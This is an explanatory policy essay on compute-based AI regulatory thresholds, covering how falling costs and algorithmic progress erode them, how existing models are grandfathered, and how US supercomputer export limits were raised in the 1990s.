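# Regulatory thresholds that move as technology gets cheaper, and how they treat existing and new AI systems

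## What a staged threshold is and what it is made of

Many laws apply only above a technical threshold. Export controls have covered computers above a given speed, and newer laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover only models that took more than a given amount of computation to train. These numbers go out of date. As the technology gets cheaper, more firms can afford to cross the threshold. As methods improve, systems below it can do what only systems above it could do when the law was written. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the number and whether systems already in use must comply with each change. A *staged threshold* settles both questions in advance. It consists of a number, a rule for changing that number, and terms for systems that existed before each change.

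California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, shows why a compute threshold may need to move. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

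By April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V4-Pro model. The company reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training, the long first phase of learning from broad data, used 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, and 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion is about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of California's threshold. California also counts the later phases of training, but those would have needed about nine times the computation of pre-training for the model to reach the threshold.

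V4-Pro is still a strong model. DeepSeek puts it three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not access, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, near OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI committed to its tests before it had results, so its estimate is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's. Even by CAISI's estimate, V4-Pro is about as capable as GPT-5, yet it falls an order of magnitude below the threshold.

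No one evaded the law here, and whether it has a gap depends on what the legislature wanted it to do. The 10^26 threshold still works if the aim was to watch the few largest developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. If the legislature wanted to watch every model with a certain level of ability, 10^26 is the wrong threshold, and it will become less suitable over time.

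### The quantities behind the number

*Training compute* is the number of operations a training run uses, and a FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute differs from a chip's speed as the distance a car has travelled differs from the car's speed, to extend a comparison in the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 chips a year.

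*Price-performance* is the amount of computation that a unit of money buys. If an hour on that chip costs $2 (a round figure for illustration) and the chip never idles, 10^26 FLOP costs about $180 million. If the hourly price halves, the same computation costs about $90 million.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives older estimates that this progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. More recently, *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that its model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as the earlier Kimi K2.

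V4-Pro is also an *open-weight model*, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can copy, run and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that V4-Pro and another recent open model perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Six parts, in an invented rule

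A staged threshold has six parts. The table illustrates each with a clause from an invented statute that requires a safety test for every model above the threshold.

| Part | Clause in the invented statute |
|---|---|
| Quantity counted | All operations the developer spends on training the model |
| Level | 10^26 FLOP from 1 January of year 1 |
| Rule for changing the level | The level halves every 1 January |
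| Exemption for existing systems | A model already on the market when the level drops below its total stays exempt |
| Modification trigger | Further training worth more than a tenth of the original total makes the model a new one |
| End of the exemption | The exemption lapses on 31 December of the year in which it began |

In year 1 three companies release models. Alder took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, Birch 8 × 10^25 and Cedar 4 × 10^25. Only Alder needs the test.

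On the first day of year 2, the level drops to 5 × 10^25. Birch is now above it but stays exempt because it was on the market before that day (the *cut-off date*). In March a fourth company releases Dogwood, at 6 × 10^25. Dogwood needs the test even though it took less compute than Birch. In September Birch's developer trains Birch further, with another 10^25 FLOP. That is an eighth of the original total, more than the statute allows, so Birch now counts as new and loses its exemption about three months early.

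In year 3 the threshold is 2.5 × 10^25, which puts Cedar above it. Cedar's developer makes a small update, using a twentieth of the original training compute, and keeps the exemption. The exemption still expires on 31 December, and from then on Cedar needs the test like every other system above the threshold.

Small changes in wording would produce quite different results. With a trigger at 15 per cent instead of 10, Birch would have stayed exempt until December. Without the last clause, Cedar would stay exempt indefinitely unless its developer altered it too much. The yearly halving also reflects the legislature's purpose, since a legislature that cared only about the biggest developers would want the threshold to rise.

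### How the AI laws fill in the parts

Three levels are in force for AI. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough marker for a general-purpose AI model. European Union (EU) law presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

The choice of which training to count can decide whether a model near a threshold crosses it. V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the EU's threshold of 10^25. That gap is smaller than the likely error of the six-operations rule, so whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold may depend on whether later training counts. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data. According to the Carnegie Endowment, California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on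 its own attempts.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that other firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring it. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning was harmless, because it usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew. V4-Pro would stay below the EU's threshold if fine-tuning added 1 per cent but would cross it at 14 per cent.

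Their last point also looks weaker now that post-training has grown more elaborate. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trains a single model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count the specialists' computation toward the final model's total, along with all the other computation used upstream of the final system, because a narrower count leaves a loophole, above all through distillation. That seems the safer choice for a legislator, though it makes the total harder to calculate and check.

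California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI statute every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. These recommendations do not change the threshold by themselves.

Modification triggers can also be hard or soft. Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it used less. The act now in force requires large developers to publish a report before deploying a "new or substantially modified" model, a standard that is harder to evade than a numerical threshold but also harder to apply.

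### Why legislators start with compute

A legislature could base its rule on what a model can do, and Heim and Koessler accept that ability is a better guide to risk. They argue for compute largely because it is available earlier and is easier to measure. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, from the planned size of the model and its data, and can calculate the total before release, so a regulator learns about the model while there is still time to ask for tests. Outsiders can also check the figure, because the company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much work they did without seeing anything proprietary. Tests of ability need a trained model, and they take skill to run and interpret.

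Compute also tracks expense, so a legislature can exempt small developers without listing them. At the illustrative prices above, reaching the threshold costs $180 million, so no university laboratory will cross it by accident. This protection weakens as the cost falls, but California's revenue test also keeps most of the act's duties off smaller companies, even if they cross 10^26.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a less capable model. Distillation weakens that argument, because a developer can train one model with a lot of compute and pass much of the benefit to another trained with little. The broader accounting rule is meant to close this loophole.

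They were writing in 2024, when a US executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order. They proposed that crossing such a threshold should require a developer to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and that the results should determine most of the precautions that follow. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift any that turn out to be unnecessary.

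### A proxy for risk

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is linked only loosely, through several steps, to the harm that legislators worry about. More compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly. Lower error tends to bring new abilities, but less predictably. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way testers score the answers. The article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, as with whether a car crashes. Whether an ability then leads to harm depends on who uses it and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

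Developers can also make a model more capable after pre-training at little cost. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold, would perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it.

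Heim and Koessler were partly answering Sara Hooker, who had doubted in 2024 that compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. They conceded that some high-compute models pose little danger and some low-compute models a lot, but argued that a first filter can tolerate such errors because closer scrutiny follows. That scrutiny corrects only one of the two errors. A harmless model that crosses the threshold undergoes some tests, after which the regulator can ease its oversight, but a dangerous model that stays below the threshold gets no further review, at least under that rule. V4-Pro is not known to be dangerous in this sense, but it is the kind of model that such a filter could wrongly miss. The filter therefore works only if the threshold is low enough to catch dangerous models, and a lower threshold costs more to administer and reaches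 smaller firms.

### What to do about existing systems

*Grandfathering* means exempting things that existed before a cut-off date from a rule that applies to new ones. The word comes from the "grandfather clauses" of Southern US states around 1900, which excused men from new voting tests if their ancestors could vote before Black Americans gained the right to. Whenever a threshold takes effect or moves, its drafters have three ways to treat existing systems.

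A revised threshold can apply to existing and new systems at once. This treats similar systems alike and exempts none for being older. But it burdens developers who followed the law in force when they made their decisions, and who may have to test, change or withdraw a product that customers already depend on.

Lawmakers can choose to apply the threshold only to new systems, which spares developers of existing ones and makes the rule easier to pass. But the rule can then exempt a larger old model while covering a smaller new one, as with Birch and Dogwood. It also gives developers a reason to release models before the cut-off date, and afterwards to keep old models in use with updates that fall just short of the trigger.

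A rule can also exempt old systems only until a set date (a *sunset*). This gives developers time to comply, and the unequal treatment of old and new systems is temporary unless the deadline is extended. The EU does this for general-purpose models that were on its market before the duties for such models began. Under California's act, the treatment of older models depends on the duty. The act requires a report before deployment for new or substantially modified models, so an unmodified older model would not need one. The duty to publish a framework applies to the company, regardless of its models' age.

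Open weights limit all three options. The developer of a closed model can switch it off on the day an exemption ends. DeepSeek could test V4-Pro late or publish a late report on it, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

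## How falling costs change what a fixed number covers

A *fixed threshold* stays the same until someone amends it, and it goes out of date in two ways at once. The first is crowding, in which cheaper computation and growing budgets bring more developers above the threshold, so a rule meant for a few companies ends up covering dozens. The second is slippage, in which better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model as dangerous as the ones the legislature had in mind can stay below the threshold. Crowding is a reason to raise the threshold, while slippage is a reason to lower it. The two problems do not cancel out because they involve different models, so a regulator can have more models above the threshold than its staff can review while the model it should worry about most is below it.

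Crowding has already happened at lower levels. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP set in 2020 would have had two notable models above it at the end of that year and 54 by the end of 2023, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). ("Notable" means, roughly, that a model is widely cited or used, cost more than $1 million, set a record or has clear historical importance.) Epoch AI, which keeps the main public database of such models, counted at least 324 models of all kinds above that level by May 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

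### The arithmetic of the two drifts

Let C0 be the training compute that some capability needs today, and let a be the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts that requirement each year. After t years the capability needs

C(t) = C0 / a^t

Suppose training a model to a given level of capability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, which is California's threshold, and the compute required falls by a factor of a each year. Any improvement in methods would then bring it below that threshold. It would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log a years, which is about 2.1 years if a is 3, 1.3 years if a is 6, and 7 months if a is 60.

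For the price of reaching a threshold T, let p0 be today's price of one FLOP and h the yearly gain in price-performance. After t years, reaching the threshold costs

P(t) = T × p0 / h^t

Epoch AI puts h at about 1.3. The leading chips get about 1.4 times faster each year, but each chip also costs somewhat more. An earlier estimate of h was 1.4. At 1.3, the price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.6 years, which is slow compared with any of the values of a above.

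The price of the capability itself, C0 × p0 / (a × h)^t, falls faster than either formula alone would suggest, because both kinds of progress lower it. The table shows this price for a = 3 and h = 1.3. It starts from the illustrative $180 million for 10^26 FLOP, which assumes that A100 chips rented at $2 an hour run at peak speed throughout. Epoch AI assumes that training runs achieve 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, which would put the bill at roughly $300 million to $900 million. A higher starting price would raise both price columns in proportion without changing how fast they fall.

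| Years from now | Compute the capability needs | Price of 10^26 FLOP | Price of the capability | Compute that $180 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $180 million | $180 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $138 million | $46 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $107 million | $12 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $82 million | $3 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |

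Cheaper hardware is a fairly small part of crowding. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training run has grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. Most of that growth comes from investment, which has roughly tripled each year, and a little more comes from longer training runs. If budgets and training times had stayed flat and only hardware had improved, the largest run would take almost nine years to grow tenfold, instead of eighteen months. A fixed threshold would therefore still become crowded if chips never got cheaper.

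Whether a crowded threshold covers too many models depends on why the legislature chose it. Algorithmic progress helps developers above the threshold as well as below it. If a is 3, 10^26 FLOP spent three years from now will achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP does today. If the legislature chose 10^26 because models at that level looked dangerous, nearly every competently trained model that crosses it later will be at least as concerning, and crowding mostly means that the regulator needs more staff or cheaper tests. If it chose 10^26 to single out the leading developers, the threshold will be too low once others cross it.

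### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Slippage depends almost entirely on a, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and nobody knows a very well. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the range of existing estimates as 1.8 to 5.3, which means that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development, gives a range of 3 to 60.

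The figures differ mainly because the studies hold different things constant. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study is one of Barnett's sources, estimated how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict standard texts with a given error. They got a figure of roughly 3. Scher, whose 2025 analysis Barnett also cites, estimated how much compute later models needed to match benchmark scores that earlier models had reached, and got the very high figures.

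IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, relays figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. They show how much those two yardsticks can differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting text after the first phase of training), at 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's internal capability index, adapted from Epoch's, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A study that measured progress by loss would find almost none in either family, despite the large gains on the index.

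Not all of that gain belongs in a, though, because Kaplan attributes it to large-scale reinforcement learning, which also uses training compute. Turning the gain into a value for a requires knowing how much compute the reinforcement learning used, and companies seldom publish that.

A smaller model also does not necessarily take less compute to train. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The result can look like a leap in efficiency even though training it took as much compute as training a larger model of the same quality would have.

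For a threshold aimed at a particular danger, the benchmark approach seems closer to right. Someone who uses a model to break into a network benefits from better data and better reinforcement learning just as much as from better pretraining, and the harm to the victim is the same whether the developer invented the methods or copied them. Sixty is the top of a wide range, so it isn't a good planning figure, but 3 may well be too low. The error compounds quickly. If a legislature plans for 3 and the true figure is 10, then after two years the capability needs only about an eleventh of the compute the legislature expected.

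### Forecasts of how many models will cross

In the spring of 2025, two groups forecast crowding. Kumar and Manning started from the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. That figure is a weighted average of the growth in their historical data (6.3) and a published projection (3.4), which they weighted three times as heavily. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models, and for the next two years, 30 per cent. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the inputs they were unsure of.

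Epoch AI instead started with the largest training run and projected its size from investment, price-performance and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year, a number that has grown by about 18 per cent annually, and assumed that the sizes of their training runs would be distributed below the largest as they have been in the past.

The table gives the median number of models above each threshold, counting all those released by the end of the year. The brackets show 90 per cent intervals.

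| End of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |

Epoch expects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios range from 61, if investment levels off after disappointing progress, to 528, if AI proves very lucrative and many companies compete near the frontier.

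The two forecasts agree fairly well through 2026, but both rely on the same database, which weakens the support each gives the other. Kumar and Manning also ran their simulation on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90 per cent range. However, they had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, so this mostly shows that it can reproduce data it was fitted to.

These are also not forecasts of how many models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out, for instance, that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that a company that modifies someone else's model might take on its own duties. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a regulator might count two.

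Kumar and Manning also tried a *relative threshold*, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest trained so far and so moves with the technology. The median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90 per cent range runs from 6 to 35. Comparing these yearly figures with the 165 in the table, which is a running total, would exaggerate the difference. The median number of new models per year above 10^25 rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, and the number above 10^26 rises from 7 to 34.

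A relative threshold would keep the caseload steady, which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. It solves crowding but makes slippage worse, because the threshold rises with the largest training run even if the models below it have become more capable. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier.

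### What the counts show so far

The early counts fit the forecasts. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. The first above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, slightly later than Epoch AI had once expected the top models to pass that level (2024). In October 2025, analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment still knew of only a few models above 10^26, which is consistent with the forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of that year.

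Counting the models above 10^25 has since become harder, partly because of slippage. Most laboratories keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI has looked for these models partly by searching leaderboards for any that score at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed 10^25, such as the original GPT-4. This worked as a first screen when only a very large training run could produce such a score. Today a much smaller run can, so a good score is much weaker evidence of how much compute was used.

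### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He credited much of the recent improvement in AI capabilities to better algorithms.

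If McCandlish is right, some of the best models fall below California's threshold. That would be a larger problem than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which also fell below the threshold but was about eight months behind the best models. California would then not require a pre-deployment report for most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic would still need a published framework as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold.

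McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the claim. Kaplan made the same claim on the same day, but he also works there. It also matters what McCandlish counted, because a total that covers only the final model's training could be well below one that includes synthetic data and the other models used in development.

Anthropic's claim that its models fall below the threshold makes the company look efficient, and McCandlish said he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But he was also arguing for a lower threshold of 10^25, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and he acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to disclose that its models fall below the threshold and then ask for a lower one. The claim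 is probably broadly true, but it would be unwise to base a new threshold on it without the underlying compute totals.

If this is true, the forecasts for 2026 may be too high. Anthropic is one of the few companies that can afford many runs above 10^26, and it seems to have made few. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes, and any count based on outside estimates would share that error. Most likely, crowding at 10^26 has been slower than forecasters expected because companies found cheaper ways to improve their models, and those methods also speed up slippage.

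The same thing seems to have happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. If that is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The loss figures in IT之家's report show a similar reversal. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Kaplan raised this because OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed pretraining loss as an industry-wide speed limit, which would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3.

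This may not continue. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Part of the apparent lack of change could be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during that period and tested them on a small sample. A lower loss can come from better methods as well as more compute, so the figures don't show whether OpenAI's recent models are above 10^26. But they make it risky to assume that training runs have stopped growing.

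McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI systems take on more of the research, even if training runs grow little. In that case a would rise over time, and using today's value in C0 / a^t would predict that a capability falls below the threshold later than it actually does.

### Computation at run time

Computation used to run a finished model can also make it more capable but, unlike reinforcement learning, does not add to the model's training total. Users can let the model reason longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one. Developers can also embed the model in software that lets it use tools, check results and try again.

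Generating a single answer takes very little compute compared with a training threshold. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 10^11 FLOP. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, and a long chain of reasoning of 100,000 tokens takes about 10^16, a billionth of the compute used to pre-train the model. A user who asks for a hundred times as much reasoning may get a much better answer without changing the model's training compute.

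Repeated attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a certain computer system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, since 0.9^22 is about 0.1. Repetition works for break-ins because the attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded. It works less well where checking an answer is slow or expensive, as when it requires a laboratory experiment, and it does not help at all if the model fails for the same reason every time.

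Extra computation at run time adds a factor r to the slippage formula. If it improves performance as much as r times more training compute would, the training compute needed for the capability falls to C0 / (r × a^t). With r = 10, the requirement falls immediately from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, a drop that would otherwise take 2.1 years at a = 3. The value of r depends on the user, who can raise it after the developer has released the model and the regulator has decided that it is below the threshold.

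*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold and the revoked US executive order both counted training compute and attached no duty to compute used at run time. It concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. That seems right if "determines" means that training compute alone sets capability. Training still affects how likely a model is to succeed on each attempt and how much it gains from thinking longer, so a training threshold remains some guide to ability. But it measures only one of two inputs, and the other, run-time compute, has become much more important since legislators chose these numbers.

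One possible consolation in Barnett's paper is that if a model needs an enormous amount of run-time computation to be dangerous, only the owners of large clusters can supply it, and governments may be monitoring those clusters anyway. This would help with the uses that need the most computation, but not much with those that need less, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

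Run-time computation also affects how many models cross a threshold, since chips answering users are not training new models. Kumar and Manning's forecasts therefore lower the training share of computation from 40 to 30 per cent in 2027. If companies shift further towards run-time computation, fewer models will cross a fixed threshold than forecast, even as the models below it become more capable in use.

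### A threshold stated in money

A legislature could set its threshold in dollars instead of FLOP, covering any model that costs more than M to train. The compute that M buys after t years is M × h^t / p0, so the equivalent compute threshold rises without anyone amending the law. In the earlier table, $180 million buys 10^26 FLOP today and 2.2 × 10^26 after three years.

With a threshold set in dollars, a small developer is never covered merely because chips have improved. But cheaper hardware accounts for less of the growth in the number of models covered than rising spending does. If spending on the largest training runs keeps tripling every year, a $180 million threshold will also cover more and more models, only somewhat more slowly.

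Slippage is worse when the threshold is a fixed sum of money than when it is a fixed amount of compute. The compute a capability needs falls by a factor of a each year, but its price falls by a factor of a × h, because compute also gets cheaper. With a = 3 and h = 1.3, the price drops to a tenth of its original level in 1.7 years, while the compute needed takes 2.1 years to drop as far. Inflation slightly offsets this by lowering the real value of the fixed sum, but at ordinary rates it is far too slow to make up the difference.

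California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have combined the two kinds of threshold, covering a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. At the illustrative starting price, $100 million buys about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so at first only the compute threshold would have mattered. With h = 1.3, the price of 10^26 FLOP falls to $100 million after about 2.2 years. From then on, the money threshold would have been the higher of the two, and the bill's coverage would have narrowed each year without a vote. Using market prices was sensible because a company that owns its chips or gets a discount could otherwise report a much lower cost than a competitor for the same training.

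Some laws apply a money threshold to the company instead of the model. California's act sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. These thresholds still exempt small firms as chips get cheaper, but they also exempt small firms with powerful models, which become more likely as costs fall. By the third year in the table, the capability that once cost $180 million costs $3 million, which a company could spend while staying far below these revenue and spending thresholds.

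## Raising the line: export controls on computers and chips

The longest record of a threshold being raised as costs fell comes from US export controls on computers. From the early 1990s, American firms needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to many countries, with speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A formula called Composite Theoretical Performance estimated the maximum speed of a machine's processors and adjusted it for the length of the numbers they handled. The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992. By 2002 it was 190,000 for sales to countries such as China and Russia, roughly equivalent to doubling every year.

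### From a list of names to a published limit

In 1984 the US and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed on the first joint controls on supercomputer exports. The controls covered the ten or so fastest machines, which were listed by name, and any newly developed computer that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that the governments never published these terms and that manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

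That limit was soon out of date. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee pressed him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not accept more than 1,500.

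The table draws mainly on Goodman and colleagues and on a Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. For 1996 to 2002, it shows the levels for "Tier 3", a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Each date is that of the announcement or rule, and some changes took effect later.

| Date | Level in MTOPS | Reason the government gave |
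|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers help in developing nuclear weapons and missiles |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Promoting exports as technology advanced |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Technology had spread and threats had changed since the Cold War |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Such machines were widely available |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Wide availability |
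| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Wide availability |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard of control remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Other countries could supply such machines |

In December 2003 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security also raised the general control level for computers, which had stayed at 28,000 MTOPS, to 190,000. Its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) attributes the increase to a revision of the list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control group of some of the main supplier countries. After that, exporters needed a licence for computers up to 190,000 MTOPS only when shipping to embargoed or sanctioned countries.

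### The two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose the threshold from evidence. They wrote that the government had previously put off reviews until industry pressure became contentious. They argued that a control on fast computers is justified only if some important military work requires them and hostile countries are capable of doing that work. They also argued that the control is workable only if governments can prevent those countries from getting the machines.

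These premises give the threshold a floor and a ceiling. The floor, L(t), is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control at time t. It equals the speed of the fastest uncontrollable Western machine or of the fastest machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A computer becomes uncontrollable when it is small, sells in large numbers through many dealers, or is easy to upgrade by adding processors. Markets took up to two years to mature after a product's launch, so L could be forecast partly from machines already on sale.

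The ceiling, U(t), comes from military uses. Let u_i be the slowest computer on which application i is still useful. Then

U(t) = the smallest u_i that is greater than L(t)

and a threshold T is valid if L(t) < T ≤ U(t). The authors estimated each u_i by asking people who did the work for the smallest machine they could manage with, then looking up its rating. Better software slowly lowers the requirement for a given problem. New and harder problems appear at the top of the range, as when forecasters move from a coarse global weather model, which ran on about 200 MTOPS, to a detailed tactical one, which took more than 10,000.

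The next table combines their forecast of L with the lowest military requirements they reported above it. It keeps those requirements at their 1995 values, although some would have fallen.

| Time | L, in MTOPS | Lowest requirement above L |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 7,000, weapons research and development |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | 10,000, military operations such as tactical weather forecasting |
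| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | 20,000, acoustic sensor design |

In mid-1995 a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 satisfied both bounds. A cautious government could set the threshold just above L and control everything it could. Setting it just below U would protect the same military uses and allow more sales. Goodman and colleagues allowed for a third choice, in which the government stops protecting a few military uses because the computers they need have a large market.

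Once L passes an application's requirement, the threshold no longer keeps that application from anyone, so raising it sacrifices no further protection. U then rises to the requirement of the next most demanding application. The control fails altogether if L passes every requirement and no more demanding application has appeared. Of the conventional weapons applications with available data, more than two-thirds already ran on computers below L.

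A threshold below L still has some effect, because a buyer who has to get around it pays more and waits longer. According to the paper, this added expense and delay shrink rapidly as machines spread, while exporters still pay to comply and the rules lose credibility. That seems right for a product sold by dozens of firms, but less so for a machine that needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

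The policy that Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on the study *Building on the Basics*, but the new limits only partly followed its numbers. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS matched the first cluster of military applications. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half of L, which makes sense only if sellers can tell who the military buyers are. The study had forecast that L would pass 7,000 by 1997, but the civilian limit stayed there until July 1999, so for about two years the US was licensing sales of machines that the study it commissioned had expected to be uncontrollable.

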